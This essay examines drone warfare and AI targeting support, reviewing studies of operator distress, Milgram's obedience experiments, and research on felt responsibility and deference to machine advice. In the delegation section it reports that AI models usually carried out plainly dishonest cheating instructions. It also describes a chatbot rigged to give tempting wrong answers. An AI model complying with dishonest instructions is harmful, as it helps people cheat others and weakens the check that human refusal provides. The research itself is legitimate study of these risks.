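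Lisa Ling, a former technical sergeant who did not fly drones herself, worked on the network that carries drone video and other intelligence to analysts. In the documentary *National Bird* (2016), she describes a commendation for helping to identify 121,000 insurgent targets in two years. The figure counts identifications, not deaths, but she was still troubled that Americans could fight a war while connected to it only by wires and keyboards. Her account is good evidence both that the system turned people into numbers, as Bauman would expect, and that someone inside it could object.

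Jevglevskaja and Galliott reject the image of drone operators as unfeeling gamers, but they also think the image of the traumatised operator rests on a handful of people whom journalists have quoted repeatedly. They warn against generalising about drone crews from so few people. One Air Force colonel's account could support both images. He said the hair on his neck stood up before he fired from a drone, just as it had in his F-16, but also that he felt no emotional attachment to the enemy and was doing his duty.

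The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou distrusts accounts of traumatised drone operators on political grounds. He argues that people once drew attention to soldiers' psychological wounds to oppose what the state made soldiers do, and that the same attention now makes one-sided killing look heroic. He may be right about how people use these accounts, but that doesn't mean the suffering they describe is invented.

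### Why watching could bring a killing closer

A bomber pilot usually drops a bomb and leaves, but a drone crew may follow a man for weeks before a strike and then stay over the wreckage to establish who died. In *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Kelly quotes Otto as telling a newspaper that drone pilots "witness the carnage", whereas other pilots get away as soon as they can. The international relations scholar John Williams has called this combination of remoteness and close observation "distant intimacy".

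Watching a target can also restore the individuality that Kelman thought dehumanization took away. An operator in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* says that you learn when a person wakes up and how he greets his friends, until you feel part of his day. By the time the order comes to kill him, the operator sees him as an individual. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee calls this re-humanising the target.

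Comparisons between crew members give this explanation little support. Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between crews who had tracked a target for a long time and crews who hadn't. High-definition video made no difference either. Crews reacted most strongly when friendly troops were in danger or when they had harmed or nearly harmed bystanders. In separate interviews with 74 crew members, negative reactions were also associated with civilian deaths and property damage, but not with familiarity with the target.

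Watching a target may have two effects that roughly cancel out. A crew that follows a man for a month may grow attached to him, but may also become more certain that he is the right man. The crew may also get bored. Mark McCurley, a Predator pilot who trailed one target for sixty days, said it was like stamping out widgets in a factory and that he was turning into a zombie. So distress may come less from knowing the target beforehand than from seeing a strike go wrong.

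Moral injury typically brings guilt and shame over a perceived wrong, whereas combat-related PTSD often begins with fear for one's own life. A drone pilot in Nevada can suffer a moral injury without having been in danger, and so can someone who has killed nobody. A British sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo watched a prisoner's beheading at work, unable to stop it, eighteen hours after getting home from a three-day school trip with children.

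The checklist in the survey of 1,084 crew members has no question about guilt or shame, so it could miss a pilot who feels guilty but sleeps well. It does include emotional numbness, which 29 of the 47 people who met the PTSD criteria reported. They felt numb toward people close to them, not toward the people on the screen. Still, this suggests that an operator who seems detached may have been harmed by the work rather than protected by distance.

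Moral injury is evidence against the claim that remote killing destroys moral agency. A person who suffers it must recognise that something was wrong, so at least that part of his moral agency has survived, though he may have recognised the wrong only after he fired.

### Who held fire

Campo also collected 22 cases in which crews had clearance to fire but held back because something about the target or its surroundings "did not feel right". They looked further and proposed a different course of action, and believed this had probably prevented unintended deaths. These cases are evidence that crews exercised judgement, but nobody seems to have checked whether the crews were right. We also can't tell how common such restraint was without knowing how often other crews had doubts and fired anyway.

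Lee's interviewees told him of a similar case in Afghanistan. An armed man came out of a compound from which Taliban fighters had been attacking for days. The crew had every approval it needed to fire, but the pilot thought the man was probably a farmer in the wrong place. The controller with the troops on the ground scolded the pilot for putting them at risk, but the pilot still refused. Grossman's scale gives no reason to expect a pilot so far from the target to refuse.

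About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees, or four or five people, had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them tried to hide it from their superiors. The squadron's records might therefore not have shown any refusals.

None of these people had to be distressed to judge well. The pilot who spared the supposed farmer may have slept soundly afterward, while someone who fired whenever he was told to may have suffered for years. One pilot said that on the drive to work he turned himself into someone who could kill "without thought, hesitation, or remorse", and that changing back on the way home was worse. He was clearly under strain, but we can't infer from that how carefully he examined a target.

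Distress also depends on factors with no obvious connection to moral seriousness. Campo found that people in squadrons that didn't usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike. Distress can also make judgement worse. Trouble sleeping was the most common symptom among crew members who did not meet the PTSD criteria, affecting about a third of them, and Chappelle and colleagues worried about its effect on attention and decisions.

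Long observation doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The Predator crew in Uruzgan watched the three vehicles for hours, but investigators still criticised its reporting.

### From the video feed to the list

An officer approving a list of targets may see only a name, a score and an address. McCurley watched one man for eight hours a day over sixty days, a total of 480 hours. The Israeli officer B., at his usual pace, could have gone through all of Lavender's names in less than half that time.

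There is therefore a good argument that AI targeting support removes the watching that made drone work distressing. The approver doesn't see the target greet his friends or the bomb kill the neighbours. If the comparisons between crew members are right, not seeing the neighbours die matters more, because he can't react to a bystander's death that he never learns about. On this view, the critics of drones predicted a detachment that was a poor description of drone crews but may prove accurate for people who approve target lists.

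The drone programme offers some support, since Renic and Schwarz conceded that dehumanization there had worked mainly at the level of policy. The people who drew up the target lists worked nearer to that level than the crews did. They mostly had data about their targets, while crews in the same campaign had to watch them. However, nobody in the sources discussed here gave both groups the same questionnaire, and the groups also differed in rank, training and age.

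The list doesn't remove watching from the whole chain, because a drone crew may still carry out the strike. That crew would see the consequences of a choice made by an officer who saw only the file. A headquarters could add video to the file. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) is about drone swarms for disaster rescue, but its point that a display's design affects what its user can notice and care about applies here too. A few seconds of video showing a man carrying shopping might make an officer hesitate, although Campo's results give no reason to expect that sharper pictures alone would do so.

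The opposing argument is that distress is only postponed. Moral injury requires knowledge of a wrong, and an officer can learn of it from a newspaper, as the one who approved the strike on the taxi driver did. The Israeli source who added 1,200 people to a tracking system recognised only later how serious that was. An approver who learns of a wrong may remember only that he didn't look. In that respect he may be worse off than a drone crew, which can remember that it watched for hours and made an honest mistake.

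The approving officer may also never learn which deaths were mistakes. If he approved 500 nominations from a list on which one name in ten was wrong, he should expect about 50 of them to have been the wrong people, without knowing which. Some officers might find this a comfort because there is no particular person to feel guilty about, while others might wonder about all 500. The studies of drone crews can't settle which reaction is more common, because crews generally saw whom they had hit.

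So far, the evidence for delayed distress comes from a few interviews with people who chose to speak. Research on drone crews also began with such interviews. Researchers could survey targeting staff and drone crews for several years after they leave, asking about guilt and shame as well as PTSD. If the lists protect the people who approve them, targeting staff should report less distress than the crews from the start and throughout the study. If the lists only delay distress, the gap should narrow, mostly among officers who have since learned about a strike that killed the wrong person.

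## Experiments on distance, division of labour and felt responsibility

Comparing drone crews with targeting staff is not enough to isolate the effect of distance, because the two groups also differ in other ways. In a laboratory, researchers can change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same, but nobody is actually hurt, and the participants may know it.

### Milgram's victims, near and far

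Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the most famous experiments of this kind in 1961 and 1962. Each volunteer played a "teacher", who read word pairs to a "learner" and gave him an electric shock for every mistake. The voltage rose each time, up to 450 volts. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

Milgram varied this arrangement more than twenty times. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results and checked them against his handwritten data sheets. Five of the versions concern distance and the division of labour:

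| Arrangement | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, and another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

Bauman drew on the effect of distance for his claim that moral concern fades as the victim gets further away. Hearing the learner scream through the wall made almost no difference, since only one fewer volunteer went to the end. Most of the change came when the learner moved into the same room, where the number who went to the end fell from 25 to 16 out of 40. Even that fall is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, but the trend across all four distances is much harder to explain by chance.

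The version in which another person gave the shocks is closer to the work of a targeting staff, although Haslam and colleagues found it in none of the ten psychology textbooks they checked. The volunteer only read out the words while somebody else, secretly working for Milgram, operated the switches. An analyst who assembles a file, or an officer who matches a bomb to a house, has a roughly similar role. The commander who approves the strike is more like the experimenter, whose instructions make someone else act. Besides numbness, volunteers may have kept reading because they couldn't be sure that stopping would save the learner when somebody else controlled the switches.

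In Milgram's obedience experiments, distance from the learner did little by itself to make participants give the maximum shock. When participants acting as teachers could choose the voltage, with the learner crying out behind a wall, 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room, 9 of 40 did, and when the instructions were recorded, 15 of 40 did. Haslam and colleagues analysed 740 people across 21 versions of the experiment, and no factor they examined had a larger effect than whether the experimenter gave explicit directions.

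Distance seems to make it easier to follow an order to hurt someone, but very few people did so without the order. This supports Kelman's idea of authorization more than it supports moral distance as an independent cause.

### Doubts about Milgram

Milgram ran the versions of his obedience experiment at different times and then compared the results, and the versions about distance included only men. Tomasz Grzyb of SWPS University in Poland raises both problems in Medical Xpress (2024) and explains that his team wanted to vary the distances within a single experiment. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that, as in Milgram's experiments, people obeyed more when the experimenter was close and less when the learner was close.

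People have also shown this kind of obedience since 1961. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 people pressed every switch in an experiment that stopped at 150 volts. They predicted that people who had first taught the learner something would obey less, and their results partly confirmed this.

It is harder to establish whether Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not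 really dangerous*, reports that most participants expressed such doubts in interviews after the sessions, though they may have exaggerated them to excuse themselves. Milgram also saw volunteers sweat, tremble and stutter, which would be unlikely if they were sure the shocks were fake.

These doubts affect the results on distance because volunteers' belief in the shocks may have varied with distance. A volunteer could more easily doubt the pain of a silent man behind a wall than that of a man whose hand he was forcing onto a metal plate. Some volunteers who stopped at close range may have stopped because they believed the shocks were real. An officer who approves an air strike has no reason to doubt that the bomb is real, though he may be unsure that he has the right man.

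Recordings of Milgram's sessions also fit poorly with Bauman's conscientious official. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 of them, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. Milgram had prescribed five steps for each shock, including announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. No volunteer who went to 450 volts followed all the steps throughout. These volunteers broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their turns, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Volunteers who stopped earlier broke it in 30.6 per cent of their turns before they refused to continue.

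In these sessions, the people who later stopped had done the job more carefully than those who continued, although Bauman expected concern for doing the job well to replace concern for its victims. The recordings don't show why the others became careless. They may have been panicking, or talking over the screams to avoid hearing them.

Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible. He called this the agentic state. But he inferred the feeling largely from what people did, and people can do the same thing while feeling very differently about it. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls his explanation "increasingly unconvincing".

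According to a rival theory, engaged followership, the volunteers continued because they believed they were serving a worthy cause, in this case science. This theory better fits the Israeli soldier who knew that shelling a residential block was a massacre but gave it a military purpose.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing changes in the world through one's own voluntary actions the "sense of agency". They can measure it by asking people how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Researchers can also measure it indirectly, using an illusion called intentional binding. When a key press is followed shortly by a tone, the gap between them seems shorter to people if they pressed the key voluntarily than if the movement was passive. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate of the gap as a sign of a stronger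 sense of agency.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, used both methods in a pilot study with 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. After each decision, a cadet pressed a key to confirm it, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later and estimated the gap. The real gaps averaged 500 milliseconds, so a cadet whose estimates averaged 380 would get a binding score of

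500 − 380 = 120.

A higher score means a stronger sense of agency. After each of three rounds, the cadets also rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

Participants played drone operators viewing a grid where grey squares stood for allied soldiers and a white square for an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, he would kill five allies. If they attacked, they might kill allies standing nearby. With 20 allies each facing a 30 per cent risk, for example, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was slightly better.

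In one round the cadets had only a basic tool for marking the danger area. In another, they also had a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. In the remaining round, the program recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever would lose fewer allies on average.

The cadets' average rating of their own responsibility was 84 with the basic tool, 72 with the scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of help lowered it significantly compared with the basic tool, though the difference between 72 and 59 could be due to chance. But the binding scores didn't change significantly with the amount of help.

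The cadets' choices didn't change much either. They attacked in 54 per cent of the cases in which an attack endangered allies, and the help didn't significantly change how often they attacked. Across all cases, they chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94.1 per cent of the time with the basic tool, 92.6 per cent with the scale and 95.8 per cent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was significant. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the program changed the cadets' moral choices, but this overstates the result, because the cadets didn't do significantly better with the recommendation than with the basic tool.

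The task also gave the program little room to influence anyone. The dangerous cases covered 15 combinations of three numbers of allies and five levels of risk. Attacking lost fewer allies in seven of them, holding fire lost fewer in seven, and the two tied in one. Cadets who calculated the losses themselves would therefore have attacked about half the time even without the program.

In the main experiment two years later, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) again had cadets play drone operators, but compared working without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The cadets had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. This time, the AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. They also said they felt less responsible when working with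 either AI.

The cadets felt less responsible even alongside the conservative AI, which leaned towards caution. This is the more surprising result, because critics of targeting software mostly worry that it pushes people to kill. If real operators respond the same way, an army couldn't restore their sense of responsibility simply by buying more cautious software.

In the 2025 experiment, binding was also stronger in the morally difficult cases, as the researchers had expected in the pilot. The pilot had shown the opposite, with a score of about 119 in the difficult cases and about 146 in the others. Salatino and colleagues had warned against trusting that result, because a programming error may have distributed the three time gaps unevenly between the kinds of case. If the later result is right, the cadets felt that the morally difficult decisions were more their own, even though they made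 them at a screen.

Binding may not reveal much about killing, however. It concerns the link between a keypress and a tone, and the cadets in the pilot didn't find out how many people their decisions had killed. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when their disobedience helped someone. A soldier who refuses a harmful order is clearly using his moral agency, so if he gets a low score for doing so, the score doesn't measure moral agency.

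The cadets' own ratings have a different weakness, because each cadet in the pilot gave three and could easily guess that the researchers wanted to compare them. A lower rating may also be accurate rather than self-deceiving, since a cadet has a smaller share of the decision if the program did part of the work.

Salatino and colleagues admit that the pilot's screen was too schematic for cadets to imagine the people the squares represented. The screen therefore resembles a target list fairly well, though it is a poor imitation of a drone's video.

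### When only one action is left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined what happens when a machine limits what a person can do. They analysed the answers of 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had up to seven seconds to respond. The screen showed six possible actions. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

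In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one failure. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions. In this experiment, felt responsibility fell only when people had no choice left, rather than gradually as the machine removed options.

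Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn designers against offering a fake choice. Their results also show a trade-off, since only the group that the machine left with a single action made better decisions than the others, and that group also felt less responsible.

The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not differ between the groups. The results section also reports no difference for the developer, but it reports a significant difference for the AI between people with one action and people with six. It doesn't make the direction of that difference clear.

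This inconsistency matters for Kelman's idea of authorization. If people with one action held the AI more responsible, they were treating it a little like a superior. Otherwise, they felt less responsible themselves without thinking the AI was more responsible.

An officer with an approve-or-reject button has two real options even though the software puts forward a single target, because rejecting it prevents a strike, at least for the moment. In the experiment, rejecting every action left the drone in trouble, and participants did this in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. (The figures for the four groups add up to 50 rejections out of 2,800, while the discussion gives 44.) So although the group with one action felt less responsible, the officer may not feel less responsible than one who chooses between several possible targets. People with two actions did not feel significantly less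 responsible than people with six.

The right comparison for the officer depends on how his headquarters treats a refusal, though the button he uses may be the same either way. He is closer to the group with one action if his commander demands an explanation for every refusal and none for an approval, and closer to the group with two if nobody minds when he refuses.

The task was also very unlike war. It was civilian and nobody could be hurt, so participants could accept responsibility for a crash without consequences for themselves. Most of them presumably had little experience of flying drones. They reported their own sense of responsibility using a single statement, after a crash they could not have prevented.

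Faas and colleagues also asked participants to explain their reasons after every decision, which may have kept people in every group more engaged. An officer who approves dozens of targets a day, at twenty seconds each, doesn't write down reasons for each one.

The Belgian pilot points to a different conclusion about the button. Its cadets could always attack or hold fire, yet they felt less responsible once the program made a recommendation. Pointing to the right answer may reduce felt responsibility more than ruling out wrong ones. The studies also measured responsibility differently. The cadets rated their responsibility for a whole round of decisions and could compare it with other rounds, whereas the people watching the delivery drone rated a single crash. A nomination with a score is more like a recommendation than a list with the bad options removed, so the pilot is probably the better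 guide to targeting support. If so, an officer would feel somewhat less responsible even when he is free to refuse.

### Delegating dishonest and selfish acts

In these experiments, a machine advised or restricted a person who then acted. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues instead studied people who tell a machine what to do and profit from the result. They asked people to roll a die and paid them according to the number they reported, so people could earn more by lying. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan says that about 5 per cent cheated when they reported the number themselves, about 25 per cent when they gave an AI explicit rules for reporting it, and more than 80 per cent when they only had to set a goal such as "maximize profit". The project included 13 experiments with over 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches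 Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*.

Rahwan describes delegation as a psychological buffer and thinks a vague goal lets people deny that they meant to cheat. The rates measure cheating, and the loss of felt responsibility is her plausible explanation for them. People who chose to delegate cheated about as often as people who had to, so the difference doesn't arise just because dishonest people prefer to use an AI. Given the choice, about half of participants delegated, and in later studies about three-quarters said they would rather do such tasks themselves.

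These participants gave their instructions before anything had happened, whereas an approving officer sees a proposal the software has already made. They were more like a commander who demands more targets or lowers the threshold for selecting them. The experiments give some support to Filler's warning that leaders may use AI as moral insulation. They also suggest that people who never see individual nominations may feel least responsible.

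In follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, explaining how the system worked didn't reduce cheating, but people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". A commander might likewise hesitate over a threshold if the screen showed how many innocent people that threshold would probably add to the list.

Köbis and Rahwan's team also found that only 25 to 40 per cent of human agents fully complied with plainly dishonest instructions, whereas the AI models usually did. This complicates Bauman's account of the division of labour, because each extra person between an order and its result adds distance but may also refuse. If 20 people using Maven really can do the work of 2,000, the army has removed a good deal of distance, but also many people who might have refused.

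In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, the law and economics researchers Tontrup and Sprigman studied selfishness by giving people $10 to divide with someone else and letting them involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35 per cent involved ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the other person significantly less. The researchers also ran a version with an ordinary program in place of ChatGPT to separate the effect of AI from that of using any computer.

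Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so some of those who did may have already decided to keep more of the money. However, generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish people, as were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that generous people find it harder to break a moral norm, and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. If this is also true of soldiers, the officers who find AI targeting support most comforting could be those with the strongest consciences.

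### Feeling responsible and having to answer for it

The experiments support the claim that people feel less responsible when a machine advises them on a decision or leaves them only one action to perform. Most of the evidence comes from participants' self-reports in simulations. Neither Salatino and colleagues nor Faas and colleagues compared a machine's help with the same help from a human colleague, so it is not known how much of the effect is due to the machine.

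These experiments provide no direct evidence about answerability, because the participants didn't belong to an institution that could investigate the result and punish them for it. An officer could lose his command over a strike even if he rated his responsibility for it at 10 out of 100. Faas and colleagues did ask how far participants should be punished for the crash, but the answers are opinions about what they deserved.

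An officer could even feel less responsible while becoming more answerable. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the final decision over an AI may become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

Rahwan also points out that logs can record that somebody told an AI to maximize profit, but not whether he meant it to cheat. A log could likewise record which commander lowered the threshold for targets, but it wouldn't establish what he expected to happen.

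## Experiments on deference to a machine about whom to strike

Belgian cadets felt less responsible for their decisions in 2025 when an AI advised them, but people who feel less responsible may still examine each case carefully. Other researchers have tested more directly whether people use their own judgement, by giving them an adviser that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

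### Cummings and the moral buffer

Two decades ago, Missy Cummings, the engineer and former fighter pilot whom Schwarz cites on lost skills, studied this problem while working on a control screen for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Tests of an early decision aid for the missile showed a potential for automation bias, and operators didn't always perform better when the computer did more of the work.

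In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings argued that the interface of a system that can harm people may create a "moral buffer", a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She had already used the phrase in the title of *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, which is about weapons that need little supervision. She thought the problem grew worse when users saw the interface as a legitimate authority, an idea that Renic and Schwarz later developed using Kelman's concept of authorization.

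The moral buffer is a claim about how responsible operators feel. Cummings proposed it as a possibility and had not measured it. The Tomahawk experiments tested how well operators used the aid, so they don't confirm it.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first involved 135 students and a humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a wall. The second involved 423 American adults online.

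Participants imagined controlling an armed drone as it visited twelve places. At each one they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. A tick on a picture meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory which mark it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It could not process the pictures, and was programmed to contradict participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right.

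Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing. During the task, participants saw only buildings, and an animated explosion if they fired.

Participants almost never changed their identification when the robot agreed with them, but when it contradicted them, they changed it in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second.

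These percentages include people whose first answer was wrong, but they allow a rough estimate of how often people abandoned a correct one. If participants in the first experiment were as accurate at the start of these trials as they were overall, then in every 100 disagreements they began with about 72 right answers, finished with about 54 and changed 58. They must then have abandoned about 38 of the 72 right answers (53 per cent) and corrected about 20 wrong ones. The same calculation for the online experiment gives about 70 per cent. That estimate is less reliable, because it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to change an answer if it was right.

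The pictures of children did not prevent this deference. But every participant saw them, so nobody knows whether people would have deferred more without them. The pictures might even have increased deference, if the fear of killing a child made people glad of a second opinion. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore be more likely to resist bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold fire.

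Participants who deferred to the robot seem to have been unsure rather than indifferent. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own answers. People who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more often. The online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had never found out whether any of its answers were right.

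Participants also couldn't check the mark again, because it had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. They could only weigh an uncertain memory against another opinion, so the experiments can't show whether people check too little. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have given way just as often to a colleague.

### West Point cadets and the general public

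Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared AI and human advice on a task where participants had evidence to check the advice against. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an adversary, but did not have to decide whether to shoot. They had a guide to three features of the wings and tail, and seven or ten seconds to answer. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep their own or change it. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

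The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These came from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which had used the same task in 2022.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer from the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, and the public in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both estimates are far lower than the rates in the robot experiments, perhaps because these participants could look at the picture and the guide.

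Under-reliance appears to have been much more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which is not a significant difference. However, there may be a problem with how they counted. They write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, which gave them 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round involved an AI, so the number of rounds with *any* advice from an AI should have been about

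236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for the cadets, and 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public.

The reported totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected good advice, and the true rate of under-reliance would be much lower than 45 per cent. The figures for following wrong advice are less affected, because only participants who changed their answers were counted.

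Relying too little on a machine can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The researchers think that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain why cadets followed less bad advice, but say they can't prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets answered three years after the public, when ChatGPT had become famous, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice questions right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

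The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, and knowledge and experience of AI. But people with a stronger background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. This weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets, though their military training may have helped in some other way.

The study also found little evidence that advice had special authority when it came from a machine. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human. The figures for the young public sample were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in the full survey of 9,000 was.

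Cadets responded much more to the description of the adviser. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was presumably no more accurate than the other. An officer who is told that his software has passed its tests similarly relies on the word of whoever told him.

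### Whether hurried people defer more

Israeli officers reportedly approved some nominations in about twenty seconds. Experiments give mixed results on whether short deadlines make people defer more. If they do, such a pace could weaken judgement even among officers who care about getting the answer right.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, people matched missiles to missions with a computer's help. They used the automation more often under time pressure, but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem.

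In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision and, in some rounds, advice from an AI. In clear cases they nearly always made the expected choice. In hard cases, where attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure and holding fire endangered allied troops, they attacked about 60 per cent of the time. Neither the AI nor the shorter deadline significantly changed how often they attacked.

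Participants' ratings of their own responsibility did change. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with the longer deadline to 71 with the shorter one. Salatino and colleagues take the deadline's effect as evidence that time pressure leads to overreliance. But feeling less responsible is not the same as relying more on advice, and the paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong advice. A study of 36 people could also easily miss a modest effect on their choices.

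Two earlier studies measured performance more directly. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit affected performance whether or not people had a decision aid, so its effect can't have come only from deference to the aid. Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice. People with 12 seconds detected fewer of the automation's errors than people with 25, which is the best evidence here that hurrying makes bad advice harder to catch.

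A more widely quoted result comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), an experimental paper from the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Gupta, applying the research to war, wrote that people's odds of accepting a wrong answer from the chatbot instead of overruling it were about three times as high when they had only 30 seconds to answer.

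In the experiment on time limits, which had 485 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6 per cent of the time without a limit and 72.3 per cent with one, so it doesn't show that hurried people accepted more wrong answers. The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pooled three experiments. It compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves, leaving out those who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With a time limit, successful rejections fell from about 18 to 6 per cent, while failed ones rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88 times the odds.

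So hurried people resisted the chatbot about as often as before, but were less often right when they did. An officer with twenty seconds could likewise doubt a nomination but have no time to check whether his doubt is justified.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants a small payment for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Those participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Targeting staff may get very little feedback of this kind.

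### How much a reviewer adds

Suppose that software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer approves all 900 correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. The 980 nominations she approves are 91.8 per cent correct, compared with 90 per cent for the software's full list. Her review has prevented 20 wrongful strikes, but a commander who thinks of it as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes is still relying almost entirely on the machine.

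More generally, with *e* again standing for the share of nominations that are wrong and *c* for the share of errors caught, the share of approved nominations that are correct is

(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* × *c*).

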